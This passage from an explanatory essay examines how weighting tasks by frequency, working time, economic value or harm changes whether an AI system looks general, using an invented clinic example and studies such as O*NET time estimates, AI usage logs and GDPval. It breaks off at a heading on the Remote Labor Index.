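# How much rare, high-stakes and long-tail tasks should count in judging whether AI is general

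## What it means to give a task more weight

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most of the mental work people do, rather than just one job, such as playing chess or filtering spam. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who arrived at it independently in 2001. Researchers still have no agreed test for it. In 2026 four academics argued in *Nature* that today's systems already qualify "by reasonable standards", as Daily Nous reported in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that much of their case rested on benchmarks (standardised tests for AI), and that success on benchmarks does not amount to general intelligence.

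Some of this disagreement is about which tasks should count, and how much. An AI that drafts letters superbly but cannot recognise a heart attack will look broad or narrow depending on how much weight recognising heart attacks gets. Rare, dangerous tasks are hard to weight because one can argue for giving them almost no weight, since they hardly ever come up, or most of the weight, since failing at them can kill people.

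### Why every battery has weights

Nobody can observe generality directly. A tester can only set a system particular tasks and record how often it succeeds, and must choose which tasks to set, since nobody can set them all. A task type is a class of similar tasks that the tester scores as one unit, such as "recognise a medical emergency". The battery is the set of task types in the test. The weight of a task type is its share of the total score, so the weights sum to one. Taking a plain average gives every type in the battery the same weight, even if the tester never mentions weights, and leaving a type out gives it a weight of zero.

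*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, describes generality as always relative to a stated scope, a performance standard and a resource budget. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) formally defines a system's generality as its expected performance on tasks drawn from some distribution, so a task's weight is its probability of being drawn. He concludes that no notion of AGI is independent of the distribution. On this view, a claim that a system is general is incomplete, and so neither true nor false, unless it specifies the tasks.

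One reply is to replace test batteries with a measure of how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) considers this measure clearer, and objects that nobody can assess a definition based on performance because the list of tasks would never stop growing. Measuring adaptation helps with the length of the list, but it still requires weights, because someone has to pick the new tasks, and a system might learn an unfamiliar card game in minutes but make no headway with an unfamiliar surgical protocol.

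### From "a wide range of tasks" to graded scales

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a well-known early framework from Google DeepMind for measuring generality, did not specify how much weight each task should get. It rated systems on performance and generality separately. Performance ran from "Emerging", about the level of an unskilled person, through "Competent", the 50th percentile of skilled adults, up to "Superhuman". Generality was either narrow, meaning a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, or general, meaning a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A Competent AGI had to reach the 50th percentile on *most* cognitive tasks. The ChatGPT of September 2023 did so on a few, such as short essays and simple coding, and was rated "Emerging AGI".

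The paper raised but did not settle the questions of which tasks should count, what proportion of them a system must master, and whether some should be compulsory. It gave no exact percentage, saying only that the figure would be very high and probably not 100%, since individual people's abilities are also uneven and they still count as generally intelligent. It called for a "living benchmark" to which testers would keep adding tasks. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* raised the same issue, and Morris told the magazine that choosing the right tasks was still "an active area of research".

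In *Levels of AGI*, Morris and colleagues expect that once a system passes the majority of a good benchmark, including tasks that testers have newly added, its undiscovered failures will be "so specialized or atypical as to be practically irrelevant". That is a sensible rule of thumb when tasks are roughly equal in importance, but it is much weaker when an atypical task can matter a great deal, as an emergency does in a clinic.

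Later scales have more steps. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that generality comes in degrees and set out six levels, from G.0 (no ability in any domain) to G.5 (the entire suite of human cognitive tasks). The Go-playing program AlphaGo is at G.1, a single speciality. Waymo's driverless car is at G.2, mastery of one closely related set of tasks, and the chatbots ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are at G.3, several domains. G.4 requires success across the majority of human cognitive domains. "Majority" suggests that each domain counts once, though the scale doesn't list the domains. The scale also doesn't measure stakes, meaning the harm done when a system fails one instance of a task. The closest measure is a separate scale for "efficacy", which rates how much an agent can change its surroundings and how consequential those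 surroundings are. Waymo's car, at E.4, ranks above both chatbots on that scale. Rating generality and consequence separately is a real alternative to including stakes in the weights.

### The arithmetic, and a clinic

Two formulas cover most of what testers do. Write w for the weight of a task type and p for the system's success rate on it. The weighted score is then

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

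or, in words, weight times success rate, summed over all the types. The single percentages that people quote for progress towards AGI, such as the 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5 in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), are scores of this kind.

The other formula, breadth, uses a pass bar, which is the success rate a system must reach on a task type to get credit for it. Breadth is the weighted share of task types on which the system reaches the bar, calculated by adding up the weights of the types it passes. The system gets no credit for a near miss and no extra credit for exceeding the bar. Breadth is closer than S to what *Levels of AGI* means by generality, while S is more like an exam mark.

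In an invented example, a clinic is choosing between two AI assistants, A and B, for four types of work: routine notes, common complaints, unusual diagnoses and emergencies. A is excellent at the first two types and poor at the others, while B is a little worse than A at the first two and far better at the others. The clinic could weight the types equally, by number of cases, by the money those cases are worth (number of cases times value per case), or by the harm at risk (number of cases times harm per failure). The pass mark is 85%.

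| | Value per case (US$) | Harm per failure | A succeeds | B succeeds | Weight by frequency | Weight by value | Equal weight | Weight by frequency × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine notes | 5 | 1 | 98% | 90% | 70% | 20% | 25% | 4% |
| Common complaints | 22.50 | 5 | 95% | 88% | 25% | 33% | 25% | 8% |
| Unusual diagnoses | 180 | 100 | 40% | 80% | 4% | 42% | 25% | 25% |
| Emergencies | 90 | 1,000 | 50% | 95% | 1% | 5% | 25% | 63% |
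| **Score of A** | | | | | 94% | 70% | 71% | 53% |
| **Score of B** | | | | | 89% | 85% | 88% | 90% |
| **Breadth of A** | | | | | 95% | 53% | 50% | 12% |
| **Breadth of B** | | | | | 96% | 58% | 75% | 75% |

Assistant A scores higher when tasks are weighted by frequency. Assistant B scores higher when they are weighted by value, equally, or by frequency times harm, and it leads by 37 points under the last of these. Each assistant's successes and failures are the same in every column, so changing the weights alone can reverse the ranking of two systems.

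A is ahead by 8 and 7 points on the two everyday types and behind by 40 and 45 on unusual diagnoses and emergencies, so A scores higher overall only if those last two types together carry less than roughly 15% of the weight. By frequency they carry 5%. Someone who thinks they deserve 10% and someone who thinks they deserve 2% would therefore both pick A.

A weighted score cannot fall below a system's worst success rate or rise above its best. B's rates all lie between 80 and 95%, so its score moves only between 85 and 90% as the weights change. A has a jagged profile, meaning its performance is very uneven across task types, and its score ranges from 53 to 94%. The choice of weights matters most for jagged systems. It cannot change the order of two systems when one beats the other on every type, and it often matters little when one is ahead on most of them. *StoreBench* (2026), a test in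 which AI agents run an online shop, recalculated its ranking of seven models under three sets of weights and found that the top four and last place stayed the same, while only closely matched models in the middle swapped.

In the breadth rows, B leads in all four columns, including frequency, where A has the better average score. A clinic that has settled on weighting by frequency must therefore still choose between an average and a pass bar, and that choice alone can determine whether A or B comes out ahead. The height of the bar can also change the result. At 90%, B no longer passes common complaints, and its breadth by frequency drops from 96% to 71%, while A's stays at 95%.

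### Where weights hide

Few testers explain why they chose the weights in their test batteries, and the listed weights alone seldom determine how much each task counts. Much of the weighting comes from how the tester chooses tasks, sorts them into types, and combines the results.

Suppose the clinic tests an assistant on 100 cases drawn at random from its files. On average one will be an emergency, but there is a 37% chance that none will be, which would accidentally give emergencies a weight of zero. More often the omission is deliberate. The company Artificial Analysis publishes a widely used index of model ability, which its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes as primarily text-based and in English. The company measures skill in other languages separately, so Swahili has no weight in the headline figure. GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, brings in economic value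 at this stage, through its choice of occupations. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) pools several benchmarks of how AI affects people. Leaving out either of two component benchmarks reversed the order of two closely matched models on the positive measures.

A question's weight also depends on how many others share its test's portion of the score. Artificial Analysis' index (version 5.0.1) averages four categories at 25% each, spread over nine evaluations. Forty hard science problems from a test called CritPt carry 10% of the total, as do 1,000 questions from another test, HLE-Diamond, while 657 office-automation tasks carry 5%. One CritPt problem therefore counts as much as 25 HLE-Diamond questions or about 33 automation tasks. That may be a good decision, but readers have to calculate these ratios themselves. The company also publishes indexes for particular professions.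 Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* explains that these weight capabilities by how often they appear in a field's real tasks. For example, an evaluation of long office projects carries 15% of the general index but 30% of the finance and accounting index.

The way tasks are grouped also affects their weight, though this is harder to spot. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, ask what the use case is when a language model translates messages on a social media platform. One could call it "social media", "translation" or "next-token prediction" (guessing the next fragment of text), and the more narrowly one describes what the model does, the less general it looks. In the clinic example, B beats A by 88% to 71% when the four task types have equal weight. If "routine notes" is split into ten types (referral letters, repeat prescriptions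 and so on), there are thirteen equally weighted types and A leads by 89.6% to 89.5%, even though both assistants succeed at the same rates as before.

Real batteries contain such duplicates. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) examined a public leaderboard that scored 4,576 models on six benchmarks. Two of the six, a reasoning test called BBH and a knowledge test called MMLU-Pro, ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96, so the average counted nearly the same signal twice. A different leaderboard had 20 categories for one skill, calling software functions, and these collapsed into 7 groups. Merging types whose scores move together is reasonable for ranking models. But testers should not merge emergencies with common complaints for that reason, because two types can rank models alike and still differ in how much harm a failure does. In the clinic, a failed emergency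 does 200 times the harm of a failed common complaint. The correlation also holds only for the models that Sha and Zhao examined, and a new model could be good at one type and bad at the other.

The rule for combining scores also matters. An ordinary average is a form of compensatory scoring, in which strength on one task type can make up for failure on another. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) includes a short proof that every weighted average with positive weights has this property. A system that always fails the critical type but is perfect on everything else scores one minus the weight of that type. A second system whose success rate on every type is just below that score will rank lower, although it is better on the critical type. In the clinic, with frequency weights, an assistant that missed every emergency and got everything else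 right would score 99%, higher than one that succeeded 98% of the time at everything, emergencies included.

Other rules let strong results make up less for weak ones. In Artificial Analysis' automation tasks, a model gets zero for a task if it breaks any guardrail, whatever else it achieved, although the company then averages the task scores as usual. Majumdar gives a variant of his measure for the weakest results, defined as the highest success rate that a system reaches on all but a chosen small fraction of tasks. When the clinic's cases are weighted by frequency, ignoring the worst 5% gives A 95% and B 88%, while ignoring only the worst 1% gives A 40% and B 80%. The choice of fraction therefore determines whether rare tasks affect the score at all.

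An assessment still has to weight tasks even if it gives no overall score. Burnell and colleagues report a profile over ten cognitive faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, each measured against a sample of adults, and do not combine them into a total. But someone must still combine many task scores into one for each faculty, and the paper does not specify how.

### Rare tasks and rare failures

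The long tail is the many task types or situations that are each rare but together make up a noticeable share of all cases. People use the phrase both for rare tasks, such as emergencies at the clinic, and for a different problem, rare failures on common tasks. Assistant A has both problems. Over 10,000 cases, it fails 50 of 100 emergencies and gets 140 of 7,000 routine notes wrong.

Putting more weight on emergencies exposes the 50 failures there but makes the 140 failed notes harder to see, because it takes weight away from routine notes. Some of those 140 may be serious. The harm figure of 1 for a failed note is an average, and most failed notes might be clumsy while one leaves out a penicillin allergy. If just one of the 140 did as much harm as a missed emergency, the average harm would be about 8, and the weight of routine notes, measured by frequency times harm, would rise from 4% to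 27%.

A tester who knows where the bad notes cluster can make them a separate task type, such as "notes for patients with a drug allergy", which turns a rare failure into a rare task with its own weight. Often, though, nobody knows where they cluster. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) starts from the observation that small changes in phrasing, length or formatting can flip a model's performance in ways that are hard to predict, so people may struggle to get useful work out of a model even when its average is excellent. Weighting can't single out failures that follow no recognisable pattern. Finding them takes many more trials of ordinary work, and keeping them down takes a pass bar for common tasks much higher than 85%, which would let through 1,050 bad notes in the same 10,000 cases.

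## Weighting tasks by how often they are done

The best argument for weighting tasks by frequency is that the score then predicts how likely the system is to succeed at the next request. This holds if each task type's weight is its share of all requests and the mix of requests stays the same. In the clinic example, assistant A's 94% means that a doctor who gives it the next case has a 94% chance of a good result. Its 71% under equal weights is the chance of success when one of the four task types is picked at random, but doctors at the clinic don't choose tasks that way.

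Weighting by frequency also means the tester doesn't have to decide how much each task matters. Two doctors who disagree about whether a missed diagnosis is ten or a thousand times worse than a clumsy letter can still agree on how many diagnoses and letters the clinic handled last year. The tester doesn't even need a list of task types, because a random sample of requests contains each type roughly in proportion to its frequency, including types nobody thought of. The score also doesn't depend on how finely the tester divides the work. Splitting "routine notes" into ten types put A ahead of B under equal weights, but under frequency weights the ten types still add up to 70%, so both scores stay the same.

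The tester has to decide whose requests to count and what counts as a single request. Researchers have mostly counted either the tasks people do in their jobs or the things people ask AI to do.

### Counting the tasks in people's jobs

The main source for job tasks is O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which divides 1,016 occupations into 18,796 tasks. Its surveys ask workers about each task in their own job. O\*NET's *Task Ratings* gives the results for 911 occupations on three scales:

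- Frequency is how often workers do the task, in seven bins from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more".
- Relevance is the share of workers who say the task is part of their job.
- Importance is an average score out of five. The survey asks how important the task is "for performance of the occupation" and does not define importance any further.

O\*NET calls a task "core" if at least 67% of workers find it relevant and its importance is at least 3, and "supplemental" otherwise.

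Most researchers who use these ratings study jobs. To judge which jobs AI may change, they typically estimate an occupation's "exposure", the share of its tasks that AI could speed up substantially, often by half or more. Exposure doesn't measure generality, because a job can be highly exposed to a system that can't do any of its tasks alone. But exposure researchers, like testers of generality, have to combine many tasks into one number, and a tester can use their weights for a test battery.

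They have not agreed on those weights. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, compiled the choices made in ten earlier studies:

| Weight given to each task | Number of studies | Meant to reflect working time? |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 2 | No |
| Importance × a measure specific to the study | 1 | No |
| Average of frequency, importance and relevance | 1 | No |
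| Core or supplemental | 1 | No |
| Frequency, converted into time | 2 | Yes |
| Frequency × time weights chosen by the researchers | 1 | Yes |
| Frequency × importance | 1 | Yes |
| Time share estimated by a language model | 1 | Yes |

In the best known of the ten studies, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues (2024) gave core tasks a weight of 1 and supplemental tasks a weight of 0.5.

### From counts to hours

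Frequency alone doesn't measure how long a task takes. A worker might answer seven messages a day, at fifteen minutes each, and spend the other 5¼ hours of a seven-hour day writing one report. Messages would be seven of the eight tasks, or 88%, but take up 25% of the time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues set out to estimate, in three steps, the share of working time each task takes in nearly all US occupations.

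They first turned O\*NET's frequency bins into instances per day. "Hourly or more" became seven, "several times daily" two and "daily" one, while rarer bins became fractions that depend on how many hours and weeks people in that occupation work. They then averaged these values across the workers surveyed. Choosing the values takes some judgement, and *Working with AI*, a Microsoft study by Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), counts "hourly or more" as eight a day and "several times daily" as three.

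The second step was to find out which tasks take longer. No public dataset records how long one instance of each task lasts, and when the researchers prompted a language model for durations directly, its answers implied more working hours than people actually work. They instead used GPT-5.2 to compare every pair of tasks in an occupation, with the option to answer "same" or "can't tell" rather than pick the longer one. They discarded the "same" and "can't tell" answers, along with any the model gave with less than 70% probability, and ranked the tasks using the remaining comparisons.

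In the third step a linear programme, a standard method for finding the best values of unknown quantities within fixed limits, turned the frequencies and the ranking into durations. Write f for the number of times a day that workers do a task and d for the unknown duration of one instance. The durations must fill a working day:

d₁f₁ + d₂f₂ + … + dₙfₙ = 7 hours

The researchers used seven hours rather than eight to leave room for lunch, breaks and tasks that O\*NET doesn't list. Each task must also last at least slightly longer than the next one in the ranking. Many sets of durations meet these conditions, so the programme selects the one with the widest gap between the longest and shortest tasks. A task's time share is its duration d times its frequency f, divided by seven.

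A ranking alone only loosely limits how long each task could take. If all we knew about the imaginary worker was that a report takes longer than a message, messages could fill anything from none of the day to 88% of it, and the widest-gap rule would give them no time. Real occupations have about 18 tasks on average, each a step longer than the next, which narrows the range. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues searched for alternative solutions, the most different ones they found were on average about 1.5 hours away from their own estimates. Spreading the time as evenly as possible, instead of seeking the widest gap, hardly changed their conclusions. In 64% of occupations, though, the conditions conflicted, and they had to drop the ranking of one or more of the shortest tasks.

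They also asked 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations to rank their own tasks by duration. The programme's ranking correlated with the workers' combined ranking at 0.50 to 0.66, where 1 would be an identical order. A typical worker agreed with the group about as closely. This is decent evidence that the programme put the durations in the right order. However, the researchers did not check the final time shares against records of how people spend their day, so individual figures are rough.

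Weighting tasks by their share of working time, rather than by whether they are core or supplemental, changes the measured AI exposure of many jobs. Under core and supplemental weights, 44% of a massage therapist's tasks are exposed, among them writing treatment plans and keeping records, but these take up only 16% of working time. For forest and conservation workers, the figure falls from 29% to about 4%, because felling trees takes far longer than tallying them. For actuaries, it rises from 37% to 89%, because they spend most of their day on a few long analytical tasks. Eleven of the 25 most exposed occupations drop off the list, nine of them clerical or customer service jobs, and the replacements include economists, statisticians and actuaries. The 25 least exposed occupations stay the same.

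How often workers do a task is a poor guide to how much of their time it takes. Rankings of an occupation's tasks by O\*NET frequency and by time share were significantly related in only 131 of 876 occupations. In those, the relationship was negative on average, so more frequent tasks tended to take up less of the day. A test of generality can therefore weight tasks quite differently depending on whether it uses frequency or time.

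In the clinic example, weighting by time instead of by cases can reverse the ranking of the two systems. Suppose a routine note takes 5 minutes, a common complaint 10, an unusual diagnosis an hour and an emergency half an hour. Unusual diagnoses are then 4% of cases but 28% of the time. Weighted by time, A scores 79% and B 87%, whereas by cases A scored 94% and B 89%. Counting cases is right for predicting whether the next one will go well, and counting hours is right for predicting how much of a day's work the system could take over. (Multiplying the hours by wages would measure economic value, which is a different position.) Neither method gives much weight to tasks that are both rare and quick, such as emergencies, which get 1% of the weight by cases and 3% by hours.

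### Counting what people ask AI to do

Logs of AI use seem to offer an easier way to measure how often tasks are done, because they record the requests themselves. The largest public effort is the Anthropic Economic Index, in which Anthropic matches anonymised conversations with its model Claude to O\*NET tasks. The latest edition, from June (Anthropic, 2026), put computer and mathematical work at roughly 30% of Claude use, although those occupations employ 4% of US workers. Management accounts for 4% of sessions and 7% of jobs.

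Use is also heavily concentrated. *What Work is AI Actually Doing?* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Rana, 2025) analysed four million Claude conversations from the index and found that 5% of tasks made up 59% of the conversations. A test weighted by that data would mostly measure performance on a few hundred tasks out of thousands.

These weights change over time. The Decoder reported that the ten most common tasks made up 19% of traffic on Claude's website in February 2026, down from 24% three months earlier. In Anthropic's June figures, personal conversations rise from around 35% of chats on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Requests for recipes run at 2.3 times their average rate at 6 p.m., and on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. With weights taken from a single day, the same system would score higher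 on a Saturday than on a Tuesday if it was better at recipes than at business letters. Averaging over a year would remove most of this variation, but not longer trends.

Measured task frequencies also depend on the product studied. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Among researchers using Claude, data analysis was the largest category. Some of the difference may come from how each company labels its tasks. Anthropic has pointed out that public collections of chats lean towards casual use, so they are not a neutral substitute.

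Microsoft's study shows most clearly how much can depend on one setting. Tomlinson and colleagues took about 100,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, from January to September 2024, and used a language model to match each one to O\*NET's 332 broader "work activities", such as editing documents. If a conversation matched several activities, they divided it equally among them. They counted an activity as "covered" if it made up at least 0.05% of use. They gave each covered activity credit for how often the chatbot completed the user's task and for how often it showed that it could handle a good part of that activity. An occupation's "AI applicability score" was the sum of these credits, weighted by each activity's importance to the occupation. Interpreters and translators scored highest, at 0.49.

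Frequency determines only whether an activity is included in this score, and O\*NET's importance ratings determine its weight. The researchers set the weight at 2 to the power of the importance rating, so a rating of 5 carries sixteen times the weight of a rating of 1. They thought a linear scale would understate real differences in importance. That is reasonable, but it is the kind of judgement that counting how often tasks are done was supposed to avoid.

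Tomlinson and colleagues chose the 0.05% threshold because it left the fewest occupations with either all or none of their activities covered. They also applied other thresholds to the same conversations. When an activity had to make up 1% of all chats to count as covered, almost no US workers had half of their work covered, with tasks weighted by importance, while at 0.01% almost all of them did. The order of occupations barely changed with the threshold, so they recommend using their scores for comparisons and not as absolute amounts. That is sensible for studying jobs but less helpful for judging generality, because calling a system general is an absolute claim, and someone would have to defend the threshold behind it.

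The applicability scores also rose over the nine months, mainly because people used the chatbot for more kinds of task. How often it completed them improved only slightly. The data are from 2024, and today's models are far better, but a measure built this way would still show growing breadth whenever users tried more kinds of task, even if the model stayed the same.

### A rare task costs almost nothing

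If a task type makes up 0.1% of cases, always failing it lowers a system's frequency-weighted score by 0.1 points compared with never failing it. Few testers would notice the difference, because with 1,000 randomly chosen cases, luck alone typically shifts a score near 94% by about 0.75 points in either direction. If the rare task is recognising a heart attack, this looks like a serious fault in the weighting.

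A defender of frequency weighting can reply that a 0.1-point drop is correct, because the user will meet that failure once in a thousand requests and the score is meant to predict how often the system works. The defender can add that rare tasks count for a lot together, since two hundred task types at 0.1% each carry 20% of the weight. In the data that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, a system that could do only the most common 5% of tasks would score at most 59%, so a narrow system can't pass as a broad one under frequency weights unless people's requests are narrow too.

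This is a good answer to the worry about many small gaps, which most systems with a weak tail have. It doesn't help with one dangerous gap, as when the clinic assistant scores 99% but misses every emergency. The defender's remaining option is to leave the score alone and report harm separately, much as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel keep generality and efficacy on different scales. Others build harm into the weights, as the designers of some licensing exams do when they multiply a task's frequency by how critical it is. Either way, the clinic needs information about harm that the frequency-weighted score doesn't provide.

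### People stop asking for what AI does badly

The other main objection applies only to weights taken from AI use. Suppose the clinic's doctors notice that assistant A is poor at unusual diagnoses and emergencies, and stop giving it those cases. Its logs now contain only notes and common complaints, so its score weighted by logged requests rises from 94% to 97%, even though A has not improved. In the extreme case, a system that can do only one thing, and is used only for that, would appear almost perfectly general.

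A study of scientists suggests that use does follow ability. For Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), the company's researchers analysed about 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026 and compared them with estimates of how scientists spend their time. They also asked 528 scientists which activities matter most to research results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) gives these figures:

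| Activity | Share of Claude chat and Cowork sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions | Share of researchers' time | Importance to results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 33.7% | 48.1% | 27.6% | Third or lower |
| Data gathering | 11.5% | 11.9% | 28.6% | Second |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 4.2% | 2.1% | 7.1% | First |

The tasks that Anthropic rated in the top fifth for AI ability made up about twice as large a share of ordinary Claude sessions as of researchers' time, and about four times as large a share of sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A set of tests weighted by Claude Code sessions would count data analysis 23 times as much as coming up with ideas, even though the scientists considered coming up with ideas the most important thing they do.

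However, people may make little use of AI for a task for reasons other than low ability. Gathering data often involves physical work. Scientists may develop ideas during sessions that the researchers labelled as something else, and some prefer to do their own thinking. In Anthropic's June survey, about 9,700 Claude users, most of them frequent users, said that AI could do a larger share of their work than the company's usage data suggested. Whatever the reason, weighting by use makes these tasks count for less than their place in people's work would justify.

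Tomlinson and colleagues argue that if many people keep using a chatbot for some activity, it is probably helping them. They found that the more people used Copilot for an activity, the more of that activity it tended to be able to handle, with a correlation of 0.64. Usage is therefore good evidence of what AI is useful for now, but a poor source of weights for judging generality, because the weights would depend partly on what the system already does well.

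The better remedy is to take the weights from the work that people do and the success rates from tests of the system on that work. Anthropic partly did this in its January 2026 index, which weighted the tasks that Claude covered in each job by Claude's success rate and the task's importance. Time shares from O\*NET could also serve as weights, and they do not shrink when people stop using a chatbot. But O\*NET can lag behind changes in the workplace, and it covers only paid work in the United States, while over a third of conversations with Claude are personal even on weekdays. Testers would still need usage logs to predict how a chatbot will do on its next request.

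## Weighting tasks by economic value

The best-known definition of AGI, from OpenAI's Charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To weight tasks by economic value, a tester can multiply the time each task takes by the hourly cost of that work. At a clinic where an unusual diagnosis takes an hour at $180 and a routine note takes five minutes at $60 an hour, one diagnosis counts as much as 36 notes.

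The argument for weighting tasks by economic value is that prices contain information a tester would struggle to collect. A task is expensive when many people want it done and few can do it, so its price reflects both demand and scarcity, whereas its frequency doesn't reflect scarcity. Prices also put very different tasks on one scale. A tester has no obvious way to compare drafting a contract with designing a logo, but businesses compare such tasks whenever they set a budget. Because prices come from millions of separate bargains, no AI company can set them to favor its own model.

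4 Gravitons' blog post *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025) defends the economic reading by comparing AGI to the word processor. "Word processing" describes a capability poorly, since typewriters also processed words and people still earn a living by writing. Everyone understands the term anyway, because word processors took over work that once employed many specialists. *ARC-AGI Series*, from ARC Prize, which runs a series of puzzle tests for AI, instead treats automating most valuable work as a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence, because a developer with unlimited training data can "buy" skill at particular tasks. How a system acquired its skill matters little to an employer deciding what work to give it, but it matters to someone who wants to know how the system would handle a new kind of job.

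In OpenAI's definition, "most" could mean 51% or 95%, and "work" may or may not include physical work. "Economically valuable" could mean that only paid tasks count, each equally, or that tasks are weighted by price, so that a $4,000 task counts forty times as much as a $100 one. Around the start of 2026, the commentator Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 met the definition. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, was among those who disagreed. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive has since restated the company's mission without defining AGI, writing only that AGI should benefit all of humanity (Altman, 2026).

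### How GDPval uses value

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built *GDPval*, OpenAI's main test of economically valuable work. They started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they picked the five mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages. An occupation counted as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were, weighted by O\*NET's ratings. This gave them 44 occupations, whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year.

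Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then turned their own past work into at least 30 tasks per occupation, 1,320 in all. The researchers gave each task a dollar value by multiplying the hours it takes by the occupation's median hourly wage. Other professionals compared the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in 47.6% of comparisons.

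Value mostly determines what gets into the test. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five from each occupation, and the headline score counts them all equally, regardless of their dollar value. Each of the 44 occupations therefore makes up about 2.3% of the score, however large its wage bill, and an occupation that just missed selection doesn't count at all. Microsoft's study of Copilot used frequency in much the same way.

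Patwardhan and colleagues note that GDPval leaves out several kinds of work, such as tasks that depend on proprietary software, tacit knowledge or communication between people. Its prompts also supply the full context. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what it needed to know. Employers pay people to work that out, so the dollar value of a GDPval task probably includes some labour that the model doesn't have to do.

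### What dollar weights would do

The 220 published tasks range in value from $12.59 to $4,114, with a median of about $175 and a mean of about $398. With equal weights, each task carries 0.45% of the score. With dollar weights, the median task would carry 0.2% and the most expensive 4.7%, as much as 24 median tasks. The top quarter of tasks by value would carry at least 59% of the weight, and the bottom half at most 17%.

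Weighting tasks by value would make the score less precise, because so much would depend on a few results. By the usual statistical correction for unequal weights, 220 tasks with this spread of values are only about as informative as 67 equally weighted ones. The full set of 1,320 tasks is even more lopsided and would be about as informative as 110. One task in it, worth $32,029, would make up 6% of the score. OpenAI therefore had a good practical reason to count tasks equally, even though the definition in its Charter is about value.

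Weighting tasks by dollar value would probably also have lowered the 2025 scores. Longer tasks are generally worth more, and models' win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. Models did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours.

The value of a task is also a poor guide to what a user saves by giving it to an AI. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that an expert's work on an average task costs $361 and that GPT-5 could attempt it for 1/474 of that. But an expert has to check the result, at a cost of $86, and redo the task in the 61% of cases where the model falls short:

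$86 + 0.61 × $361 ≈ $306

With the model's fee of less than a dollar included, the saving is about 15%. A system that succeeds less than half the time thus captures only a small part of the value of the work it attempts. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Experts they asked to grade GPT-5's failures rated roughly 3% as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and recommendations to commit fraud. If tasks were weighted by dollars, such a mistake on a $200 task would lower the system's score no more than a badly formatted $200 report would.

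### GDPval and its successors in late 2026

OpenAI's economists still use GDPval, and in *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) they compared gains on it with changes in how businesses use OpenAI's models. Departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval tended to shift more of their use to OpenAI's most capable models. The correlation across 19 departments was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). This is weak evidence that the test tracks what businesses value, because with so few departments, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 15% of the time.

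OpenAI published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. EconoTimes noted this and concluded that it was unclear whether the model met the economic standard in OpenAI's definition. The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, instead featured newer tests such as AutomationBench, which covers business workflows, and Agents' Last Exam. Artificial Analysis maintains its own version of GDPval but leaves it out of its main index, which now uses three other tests for knowledge work.

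Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, think it is a mistake to choose tasks by share of GDP or from O\*NET, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from the few sectors where the most capable models pay for themselves. Their test covers eleven fields, including chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and deliberately omits government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% at launch in early November. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead by the end of the month, and that many tasks already can't justify the price of a top model.

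Excluding valuable work that a cheaper model already does well is sensible for an investor, but harder to defend in a test of generality. An AI could run a government office superbly and get no credit for it because a cheaper model could already do the same.

Scores on tests of valuable work range widely. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5% on long tasks from investment banking, corporate law and consulting in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. Epoch AI, a research group, tried six models on real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Both tests plausibly measure valuable work, so a high score on one is little evidence that a system can do most of it.

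### Using real prices: the Remote Labor Index

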